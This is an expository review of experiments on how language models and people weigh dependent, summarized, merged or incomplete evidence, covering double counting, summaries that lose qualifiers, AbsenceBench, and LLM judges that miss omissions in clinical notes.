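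*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count two papers on the same medical trial as independent evidence. In one case, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a migraine drug trial and two further papers, one a later analysis of the same trial and the other from a separate trial. When asked which of the two was independent, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when asked in a fresh prompt to assess the combined evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It did the same for two other treatments, although it handled exact repeats correctly.

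Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine papers from the same trial. In two further cases, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to the separate trial. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the labels. The tests covered only five medical cases, so the error rates may not hold for other subjects.

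Zhang, Jiang and Lu found less double counting when the scenario stated where each report came from. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second messenger pass on the same observation moved them by 6. A separate observation from the second messenger moved them by 59. A good result in one format doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Independent evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in this format but by less than 1 in another.

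Most reports from one source fall somewhere between perfect copies and fully independent reports. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built puzzles with an exact correct answer for any degree of dependence. Two sources each supply three reports, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, as about 1.7 or 1.3 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and as one if they are all copies.

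When the prompt stated how much the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly the right weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports. If one report justifies moving from even odds to a probability of 65 percent, three copies of it still justify only 65 percent, but Haiku's weighting would give about 86 percent.

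Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when the reports' errors were independent. Opus and Sol also became less accurate in the independent case, because they had been weighing the reports correctly and the instruction made them discard good evidence. The reader therefore needs to know both that reports share a source and how far they depend on one another.

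Layout can have a similar effect on small models. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words as either one record or four. Across four small open models, splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. Dividing one informant's account into four bullet points might also make it more persuasive, although Liu and colleagues did not test briefings.

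Repetition can override source credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that had preferred a credible source switched to a less credible one when the less credible source's claim appeared more than once. Telling Qwen models to consider credibility only partly reduced this effect.

A writer can avoid much of the problem by grouping reports under their original source and saying how they are related, for example "four reports, all from one informant". The stronger models in these experiments generally made good use of such information. For a small model, merging the copies first is probably safer, provided the writer knows they are copies.

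## Experiments on summaries and merged reports

Experiments on summaries measure the combined effect of selection, order and wording, which other experiments test separately. They are also closer to ordinary practice, where people change a report's framing unintentionally by shortening it.

In the most detailed of these experiments, Lee and colleagues had one model summarize company disclosures for another. The disclosures came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered three quarters of fiscal 2025. They consisted of 300 management discussions from quarterly filings, in which executives explain the company's results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. The summarizer had to write exactly 20 bullet points, which came to about 4 percent of the original length.

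Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as readers. Each gave probabilities that the text pointed to a share return below −5 percent over the next quarter (bearish), above 5 percent (bullish) or in between (neutral). Lee and colleagues told them to use only the text and no other information about the company or the market.

### How often summaries changed the judgment

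An invented case shows why Lee and colleagues report the total variation distance as well as the share of decision flips:

| Text | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish | Distance from full filing | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filing | 20% | 45% | 35% | | |
| Summary A | 15% | 40% | 45% | 0.10 | Yes |
| Summary B | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.30 | No |

Summary A changes the probabilities by 5, 5 and 10 points, and half of that total is 10 points, or 0.10. This small shift changes the reader's leading answer from neutral to bullish because the reader was nearly undecided. Summary B moves the probabilities three times as far but doesn't change the leading answer, because it makes the reader more confident in the answer that was already leading.

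When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries, the readers' leading answer changed for 31.5 percent of filings and 24.9 percent of calls. When the readers reread the original instead, it changed for 7.0 and 5.7 percent. Subtracting this noise leaves a summary effect of about 24 percentage points for filings and 19 for calls. All four summarizers that Lee and colleagues tested caused more than twice as many changes as rereading did.

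The average distance for filings was 0.153 with a summary and 0.050 with rereading. The shift with a summary is modest for a flip rate of almost a third, so many of the flips were probably in filings where the reader had no strong initial preference. An investor who acts only on strong signals would have less reason to worry about those flips.

Longer summaries helped only partly. Lee and colleagues varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents, using one of the readers. The distance fell as the summaries got longer, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the noise floor.

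### Lost qualifiers

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each document into single facts and label each one as a main result, a qualifier or background. For example, a rise in sales was a main result, while a comparison with last year, an offsetting cost or a warning that the rise might not last was a qualifier.

Qualifiers made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but 9 percent of those in the summaries. Each 20-bullet summary contained about two qualifiers, instead of the five that would match the filing's mix. The share of qualifiers fell less for calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

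Lee and colleagues then tested whether the missing qualifiers had caused the reader's answers to change. They added the omitted qualifiers to the end of each summary that had changed the answer, then had the reader try again. For filings, this restored the original answer in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they instead added the same number of background facts or facts picked at random from the same filing. For calls, adding qualifiers restored it in 33 percent of cases, compared with 19 to 27 percent for other facts.

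So qualifiers matter more than other facts, but they explain only part of the problem. Adding almost anything reversed some of the flips, as one would expect if the reader was close to undecided. Nearly two-thirds of the flips in filings remained after the qualifiers were restored, and some of those may have come from missing main results, which Lee and colleagues did not restore separately. Their sorting also slightly favoured their hypothesis, because their instructions defined a qualifier as a fact whose removal would change how the reader interprets a main result. It would have been surprising if restoring such facts had made no difference.

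Part of the loss may also come from the summary instructions, which required exactly one fact in each bullet. "Sales rose 12 percent, mostly because of one large order" contains two facts, so the summarizer would have to use a second bullet for the large order or leave it out. Real reports often have similar rules, such as a one-line limit for each item, and writers who follow them will tend to drop the second half of such sentences.

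Language models also drop qualifiers when they summarize scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions broader than the studies supported. For example, a summary might say that a drug helps patients and omit that the trial included only young men. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all the models tested are now out of date.

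Most of the models in that study overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. This may be because a summary can be too broad even when each sentence is accurate, so a model that checks each sentence for errors may find nothing to fix. A more specific instruction about what to keep seems more promising, and Lee and colleagues tried one.

### Summarizers that lean in different directions

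Lee and colleagues also compared summaries of the same document by different models. On average, two summarizers led the reader to the same answer for 75 percent of documents. Some of the disagreement on the rest is noise from the reader, but the summarizers also differed in direction, with some making the reader more bearish about a company and others more bullish.

An organization that uses one model to summarize everything will therefore get the same lean in every summary. If an official reads fifty of these summaries and most sound worrying, some of the agreement may come from the model. Several reports from one informant pose a similar problem, but here the underlying sources may be fully independent, and a list of them would not reveal what the summaries have in common.

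### Asking for qualifiers and auditing rival summaries

The simpler of Lee and colleagues' two main remedies is a better prompt, with instructions to keep the comparison that gives each number its meaning and to include caveats that would materially change the interpretation. In the other, two models each write a summary with this prompt. A third model then looks for disagreements between the summaries, searches the original for the relevant passages, and picks the summary that overstates the evidence less. If they are about equal on that, it picks the one that covers more of the important passages.

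The table shows how often each method changed the reader's answer. For comparison, it includes two alternatives, one in which the summarizer handled the document in separate chunks and one in which a model merged two summaries without seeing the original.

| Method | Filings | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Simple summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary of each chunk, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
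| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary with a request for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audit of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The new prompt lowered the flip rate by about ten points for filings, which had lost the most qualifiers. For calls, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The prompt also told the summarizer that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment from the bullets, asked it to preserve the direction and confidence of the original, and allowed each bullet to contain a whole point instead of a single fact. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from each change.

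The writer of a situation report can follow the advice about comparisons and caveats but may not know what decision the reader will use the report to make. A summary written to preserve one judgment, such as whether an army will cross a border, may be a poor guide to another, such as where to send aid.

The audit did slightly better than the prompt alone, but that difference could also be due to chance. It clearly beat the simple summary for filings, and cost $9.07 for the full set instead of $6.69. In early trials, Lee and colleagues also let the auditing model edit the summaries, but its edits tended to damage the context they were meant to keep, so in the final version the model can only choose.

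Even with the audit, summaries of filings caused flips about 12 points more often than rereading did. This may be partly because the audit concentrates on disagreements between the two summaries. If both leave out the same warning, nothing prompts the auditor to look for it. Adding a third or fourth summarizer would help only if it tended to include different information.

### The Lockheed Martin call

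One of the audits concerned a call in which executives of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin discussed Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system. They described the opportunity as fluid and said they could not yet put a figure on it. They also said the company had recorded losses on some older programmes, but that they could not guarantee there would be no further problems.

GPT-5.4 mini's summary included the line "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" but left out the warning about older programmes. The other summary, by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, included the warning, the view that Lockheed was well placed, and the caveat that nobody could quantify Golden Dome until the government had settled its design and budget.

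The auditing model searched the transcript for the passages behind these claims, judged that the first summary was more likely to overstate the evidence, and chose the second. It had not seen how either summary affected the reader model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The reader's judgment was neutral when it was given the full transcript or the second summary, but bullish when it was given the first.

Golden Dome was probably a source of possible growth for the company, so the line in the first summary is hard to call false. But the summary made that growth sound more certain by changing "cannot yet quantify" to "main new upside". Both summarizers had received the improved prompt, which called for the kind of caveat that GPT-5.4 mini dropped. Lee and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a success, so it is weak evidence of how often the audit picks the better summary.

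### Whether the full text is the right standard

A summary may sometimes lead to a better judgment than the full text. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this with a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They gave it the original disclosures, simple summaries or audited summaries, and measured how well its ranking of companies matched the companies' returns in the next quarter.

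The product did best with audited summaries. The correlation between its forecasts and the actual returns was 8.3 percent higher than with the full documents and 23.8 percent higher than with simple summaries. Simple summaries therefore did about an eighth worse than the full documents. Since the audited summaries added no information, the forecasting model must have been using the full documents imperfectly, so some of the changes that count as flips could be corrections.

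This result calls for caution because it comes from one product over three quarters, and Lee and colleagues report only relative changes. A very weak correlation that improved by 8.3 percent would still be very weak. The result does suggest that comparing a reader's judgment of the summary with its judgment of the full text gives a useful warning sign but an imperfect measure of quality. The product uses the comparison roughly as a warning sign. If a summary changes the judgment, the system tries the audit, and it goes back to the original document if the audit doesn't resolve the difference.

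Executives write the discussion in the quarterly filings that serve as originals in these experiments, and they usually want investors to think well of the company. If a summary stated the results but dropped the executives' favourable explanation, the reader's answer could change from bullish to neutral, and Lee and colleagues would count that as lost fidelity. In their improved prompt, they even instruct the summarizer to keep management's framing when it affects the interpretation. A summary that scores well on this test may therefore pass on the bias of its source.

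Finally, the standard depends on the reader. Both readers were small models, and Lee and colleagues note that they did not compare the results with human analysts' judgments. A stronger reader might make better use of the full document, in which case replacing it with a summary would do more harm. It might also detect that an important comparison was missing and become less confident, which would reduce the harm.

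### Merging reports that disagree

Each company disclosure had a single source, but a situation report usually merges many sources, which may contradict one another. Lee and colleagues cite several studies of how merging affects these disagreements. Lei and colleagues (2024) found that summaries of opinions can amplify the majority view and weaken the minority one. Aghaebe and colleagues (2026) found that models may settle a disagreement while writing, without mentioning it, and so suppress the minority position.

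A minority report can be the most informative one. Suppose ten observation posts each watch a different stretch of the border river. Nine see no bridging equipment and one sees a bridging unit. A merged report could truthfully say that most posts see no bridging equipment. This would reassure a reader, even though an army needs only one place to cross and the nine other reports, which cover different stretches, do not contradict the sighting.

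Other disagreements are real, and the right way to merge them depends on their cause. If two analysts have read the same file and one calls a crossing likely and the other unlikely, "roughly an even chance" may be a fair compromise. But if one has seen an order to advance that the other hasn't, that estimate is much too low. A merged report that gives only the middle figure hides the disagreement, as "most agencies believe" did in the Iraq estimate, so the reader doesn't know to ask which case applies.

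Merging can also reduce errors. When Lee and colleagues had a model combine summaries by two different summarizers, the flip rate for filings fell by about six points, although the merging model never saw the filing. Each summary presumably contained facts the other had missed. Lee and colleagues also gave the model instructions that favoured this result. It was not to take a majority vote, and where the summaries differed it was to use cautious wording or keep both views. The studies of opinion summaries suggest that a model may not do this without being told to.

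Summarizing a long document in chunks and joining the results did not help in the same way. For calls, it caused more flips than a simple summary. For filings, it was worse with Gemini as the reader but better with Claude. The poor results may have been partly because a claim and its caveat were in different chunks, so the model summarizing the claim was not given the caveat.

### Summaries of summaries

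A report may go through several rewrites before it reaches a decision-maker. For example, a field office summarizes its interviews, headquarters merges the field reports, and an aide shortens the result for a minister. Among the studies that Lee and colleagues cite, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found that text can become steadily more distorted as models repeatedly rewrite it. Laban and colleagues (2026) found that models also damage documents when users delegate longer editing work to them.

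Even a careful writer can lose a great deal over a chain like this. If each rewrite has an 80 percent chance of keeping a particular caveat, and the rewrites are independent, the chance that it survives five of them is:

$$0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

If the main claim had a 98 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it would still be there 90 percent of the time. The final reader would then usually see the claim without its caveat, even though no single writer had done much wrong. These rates are invented, and real losses would not be fully independent. A caveat that one model keeps is probably one that the next model will keep too, which would slow the loss. But each version is normally shorter than the last, which would speed it up.

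Later writers can restore the caveat only if they have the source file. If each writer works from the original, most of the losses don't accumulate, but everyone has to read more. For a model, the extra reading may cost only a few cents per document, whereas organizations of people often use a chain solely to avoid that reading.

### Effects on people's decisions

A summary can also change the decision when the final reader is a person. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of product reviews and news interviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. The summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5 percent of cases, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases,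 compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals.

Alessa and colleagues say people were 32 percent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means people chose to buy about 60 percent more often.

The researchers deliberately picked examples in which the summary had changed the sentiment dramatically, for instance from negative to positive, so the figure does not describe the typical effect of an AI summary. Such examples seem to be rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of four models' summaries of product reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage people from buying. The experiment shows that people follow a summary whose tone is badly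 wrong, but not how much they respond to the smaller shifts that occur more often.

A change in sentiment is not always an error either. In one example from the earlier version, a customer praises a tablet for several sentences, complains about its storage, and ends by saying they plan to return it. The sentiment software classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative. Given the planned return, "negative" seems the better description, and a shopper might learn more from the summary than from the review.

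Alessa and colleagues also found that about 10 percent of the summaries drew more on the beginning of a text than on the middle. Order can therefore affect a judgment twice, first by influencing what the summarizer keeps and then by influencing the reader. They tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and problem. In the earlier version, for example, giving each third of the text its own share of the summary made one model's summaries cover the source better overall, but the proportion that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0 to 15.1 percent. Most of the models were small or old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

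People may not realize how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants said it was. A warning that AI summaries are unreliable might not help these readers much, since they were already sceptical.

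Reading summaries can also affect the advice people later give. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about a topic from either a chatbot or ordinary web searches. The chatbot users learned faster but afterwards offered fewer concrete facts and gave more similar advice. If several advisers prepare with the same chatbot, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

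### Effects on memory

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether witnessing an event helps people catch errors in a summary of it, using animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. They first asked two models to summarize the videos, and most of the summaries omitted the collision. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 19 of their 20 summaries of two short clips did not mention the collision.

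This failure may be one of visual recognition. A model summarizing a written report is given the words "the car hit a pedestrian", whereas a model given a video clip must first recognize the collision. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models select what to keep from a text.

The second part of the study tested memory. Each of 331 people watched a clip in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then answered questions about what they had seen. Those who read the accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for those who read the misleading one. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50 percent.

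Participants did no better when they believed an AI had written the summary than when they believed a person had, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Neither their trust in AI nor their familiarity with it made a difference.

The gap of almost 39 points probably overstates the harm from the error alone, because the people in the comparison group had just read the correct answer. The researchers inserted the wrong sign into the summaries, so the experiment shows the effect of a false statement about one detail. It does not test whether leaving out the collision would have made people forget it.

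It is also unclear how many participants really remembered the wrong sign. Someone who is unsure what the sign was has some reason to believe a confident description they have just read. This would be a sensible inference from bad evidence, like a model's sensible judgment from a bad summary. Either way, the witness can no longer independently check the text. An official who attended a meeting and approves an AI-written record of it the next day may be confirming details that came from the record itself, so a recording or notes made at the time would be a safer basis for corrections.

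## Experiments that leave evidence out

An experiment, unlike a summary, can remove a few chosen facts and leave the rest of the text unchanged, to test whether the reader notices the gap and allows for it. Psychologists tested people this way long before anyone tested language models, and found that people did poorly.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

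Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students with the full tree had attributed 39 percent of failures to those three branches and 7.8 percent to "all other problems". The group with the shorter tree should have attributed about 46.8 percent to "all other problems", but its figure only doubled. Roughly 30 of the 39 points went to the branches still on the tree. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car less likely to fail to start.

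The instructions said the list of branches was probably incomplete, but they also called the branches "major deficiencies", so a reader could reasonably assume that whoever drew the chart had included the most common causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, called this explanation credibility and tested it against two others, that the missing causes do not come to mind and that the categories are ambiguous. The explanations suggest different remedies. A fuller list would help a reader who can't think of the missing causes, but a reader who trusts the chart too much needs to know how its author chose the branches.

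In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, but they still did not fully adjust for it.

### One side of a court case

The students with the shorter tree may not have realized that anything important was missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) ruled out this explanation by repeatedly telling readers that they were seeing only one side.

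The 137 participants read about six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had a union official arrested for refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and the official sued for false arrest. Some participants read the background and one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides had ruled for the plaintiff. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, so the other side's case was fairly easy to anticipate.

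Participants predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, and 11.3 after reading both. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number. One-sided readers gave slightly narrower ranges than two-sided readers (10.4 votes against 11.1), but their predictions were no more accurate, and those who saw only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. When actors delivered longer versions of the arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups' predictions grew from 2.8 to 4.9 votes.

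In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues reduced the bias with a simple question. They asked half the participants to rate whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, and the gap fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. These participants expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to come much more from failing to think about the other side than from a low opinion of it.

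McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a weak case for one side often made people more confident in the opposing side. This can be good reasoning. A lawyer has every motive to present the strongest case available, so a weak case suggests that there isn't a better one. Similarly, an alarming report is especially alarming when its writer prefers to reassure.

The same design would also work for language models. A researcher could give a model one side of a case, tell it in half the trials that the other side is missing, and compare its answers with those it gives after reading both sides. If the warning brings the one-sided answers closer to the two-sided ones, the model probably hadn't detected the omission on its own. If the warning makes no difference, the model may have detected the omission but failed to adjust for it.

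### Finding lines removed from a document

Missing text is easiest to find when the reader also has the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked them to list the missing lines, a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and changes to computer code.

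The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing, so a model can't get a high score by copying the whole original. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
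| o3-mini | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |

Thinking before answering raised Claude's average across the three kinds of document from 66.9 to 69.6 and Gemini's from 63.6 to 71.2. The models generated about 8,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) per task to do this, more than the two documents contained. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

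The models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out a long missing passage without interruption but has to keep stopping and starting when the missing lines are scattered. This is discouraging for situation reports, where a single missing line may be crucial.

Three of the models were much better at finding lines that the researchers had added than lines they had removed. They scored about 99.5 on added lines in poems and at least 86.2 in code. But the added lines came from Harry Potter, and these stand out in a computer program even to a reader who hasn't seen the original program. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much harder it is to find omissions than additions.

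Fu and colleagues think the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which most language models give weight to relevant parts of the text. A deleted line, unlike an added one, leaves nothing in the copy for the model to give weight to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. With the markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average, without thinking, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

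The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. Either way, the result is useful to writers, because a line such as "Reservists: not checked" gives the reader something to act on that omitting the subject would not.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may well do better. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, because their task only requires comparing lines.

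### Missing facts in clinical notes

Doctors now use AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the scribes' errors. Developers often check large numbers of notes with a second model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges detect what a note leaves out.

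The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one fault. In 293 pairs, the faulty note omitted a fact from the consultation. In another 202, it contained an added or altered fact. The researchers tried eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model with its reasoning switched off. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

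The judges rated the faulty note below the complete one 79 to 94 percent of the time when facts had been added or altered, but 50 to 63 percent of the time when facts had been left out. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent. A Gemini model had the same weakness in this test, although one version of it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and raised few false alarms.

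In practice, a judge sees only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges that looked for missing information flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions but also 32 percent of the complete ones, so their warnings would be of little use to a clinic.

Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The task was different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

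A good note leaves out much of what the patient said, so an omission is not always a mistake. Fox and colleagues therefore graded each missing fact by how much it mattered. Their best judge did somewhat better with critical facts (68 percent) than with peripheral ones (57 percent).

### Replacing "what is missing?" with a checklist

Asking for a score, taking several votes and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a judge that could reliably tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one judge's prompt did not help either. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13 to 26 percent, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12 percent.

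Replacing the open question with many small ones worked better. In this method, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes doubtful facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, answering questions such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

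Fox and colleagues also found a method that needs less compute and only a single prompt. An automated search had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check them one by one. The prompt did not help when reasoning was switched off, because the judge had no room to carry out the instruction, but it worked when the judge could reason at length.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
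|---|---|---|
| Best yes-or-no judge | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Best scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Check of about 62 ungraded facts | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Checklist, flagging absent critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The third row shows how a checklist can fail. No ordinary note contains all 62 facts, so a judge that requires all of them will flag nearly every note. Someone has to decide which facts matter before the judge starts checking.

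Averaging the answers also makes a checklist less effective at detecting omissions. With about 38 facts to check, one missing fact lowers the share present by only 2.6 percentage points, and complete notes vary enough to hide that drop. In a smaller test on consultations that Fox and colleagues had set aside, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent of the notes with omissions, while an average of the same answers caught 7.6 percent with the same number of false alarms.

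Answering separately for each fact seems to matter more than having the list. On those consultations, a scoring judge without a list ranked omission pairs correctly 57 percent of the time. Giving it the list raised this to 63 percent, and requiring a separate answer for each fact raised it to 79 percent. The original judge, still without a list, reached 67 percent when allowed to reason at length, so extra reasoning recovered only part of the difference.

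Even the better methods miss most omissions. Suppose one note in ten has an omission like those in the test. If the single prompt flags a note, the odds that it has an omission are:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.369}{0.062}\approx 0.66$$

That is a probability of about 40 percent, which justifies a second look. But if the prompt passes the note, the probability falls only from 10 percent to about 7, so a pass is weak evidence that a report is complete.

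Fox and colleagues used lists of facts to build the test, which may be why such lists helped judges pass it. They reply that a simpler checklist with entirely different prompts ranked the notes about equally well. A doctor also sided with the checklist over the best ordinary judge in all ten disagreements reviewed. The doctor didn't know which system had given which verdict but had co-written the paper, so an outside review would be more convincing.

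The methods need adjusting before anyone uses them elsewhere. On real notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt's cut-off would have flagged 44 percent of the notes that an earlier check had cleared. Both methods also did poorly when a fact was missing from its usual place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 7 percent of these cases and the rule about critical facts caught none. These misses are partly defensible, because someone who reads the whole note will still learn the fact. They are more serious if a doctor reads only the section where the fact is missing, or if another model summarizes only that section.

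### Gaps a reader can and cannot detect

The judges in these experiments had the original document or the transcript. A model reading a situation report usually has neither, so it can detect a gap only from the report and its own background knowledge.

A model can detect some of the gaps in a report. If it has learned that an army needs bridging equipment to cross a river, it can detect that a report on a possible crossing doesn't mention any. It can also detect that a report on five provinces describes only four. But if the report leaves out the army's autumn exercise, and the model has no other information about it, there is no sign in the text that the armoured units might be there for a harmless reason.

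Overlooking the bridging equipment is a mistake that better reasoning could correct, but leaving out the exercise is not. Even so, a model that leaves it out should not be certain of its conclusion. It should assign some probability to explanations it cannot name, as the students should have done when they filled in "all other problems".

A checklist could help with detectable gaps even without the source file. Before opening the report, the model would list the facts needed to judge whether a crossing is coming. It would then mark each item as found, looked for and not found, or not mentioned. The list comes first because one written afterwards may just repeat the report. Fox and colleagues took the same precaution by hiding the note from the model that listed the facts. But their lists came from a transcript, so their results don't show how well a list based on general knowledge would work.

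### Answering without enough information

A model that notices missing information still has to decide what to do about it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) discusses this problem for people who go to court without a lawyer, who often leave out material facts because they don't know which facts matter. The problem is usually absent from tests of legal reasoning because they give models facts that an expert has already selected and ordered.

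Lou and Shin report that in a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of prompts with missing details, models filled in those details by themselves 41.1 percent of the time. This figure probably includes guesses that matched what the user wanted, so it should not be read as an error rate. But results from incomplete prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed.

A model can also abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. According to Lou and Shin, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) called abstention an unsolved problem and found that larger models were little better at it, and that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at it on average. Yet reasoning helped models find missing lines and missing clinical facts, at least when they had the source. Reasoning may make a model better at finding a gap when asked to look for one, but also more inclined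 to answer despite a gap when asked a question.

Partial evidence can also make a model too confident. Joren and colleagues (2025) found that leading models often invented an answer when they had too little information, and became more confident as they received more text, even though it was still insufficient.

Kim and colleagues studied how evidence affects the confidence of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They gave the models school mathematics problems with a full worked solution, about half of its sentences, or no solution.

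| Solution provided | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo: correct | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 7.8% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| About half | 96.0% | 66.6% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| All | 99.8% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 97.0% |

Half a solution helped the models, so some increase in confidence over having none was justified. But GPT-4o's accuracy was about 20 points lower with half a solution than with a full one, while its confidence was only 3 points lower. Both models are now old, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better.

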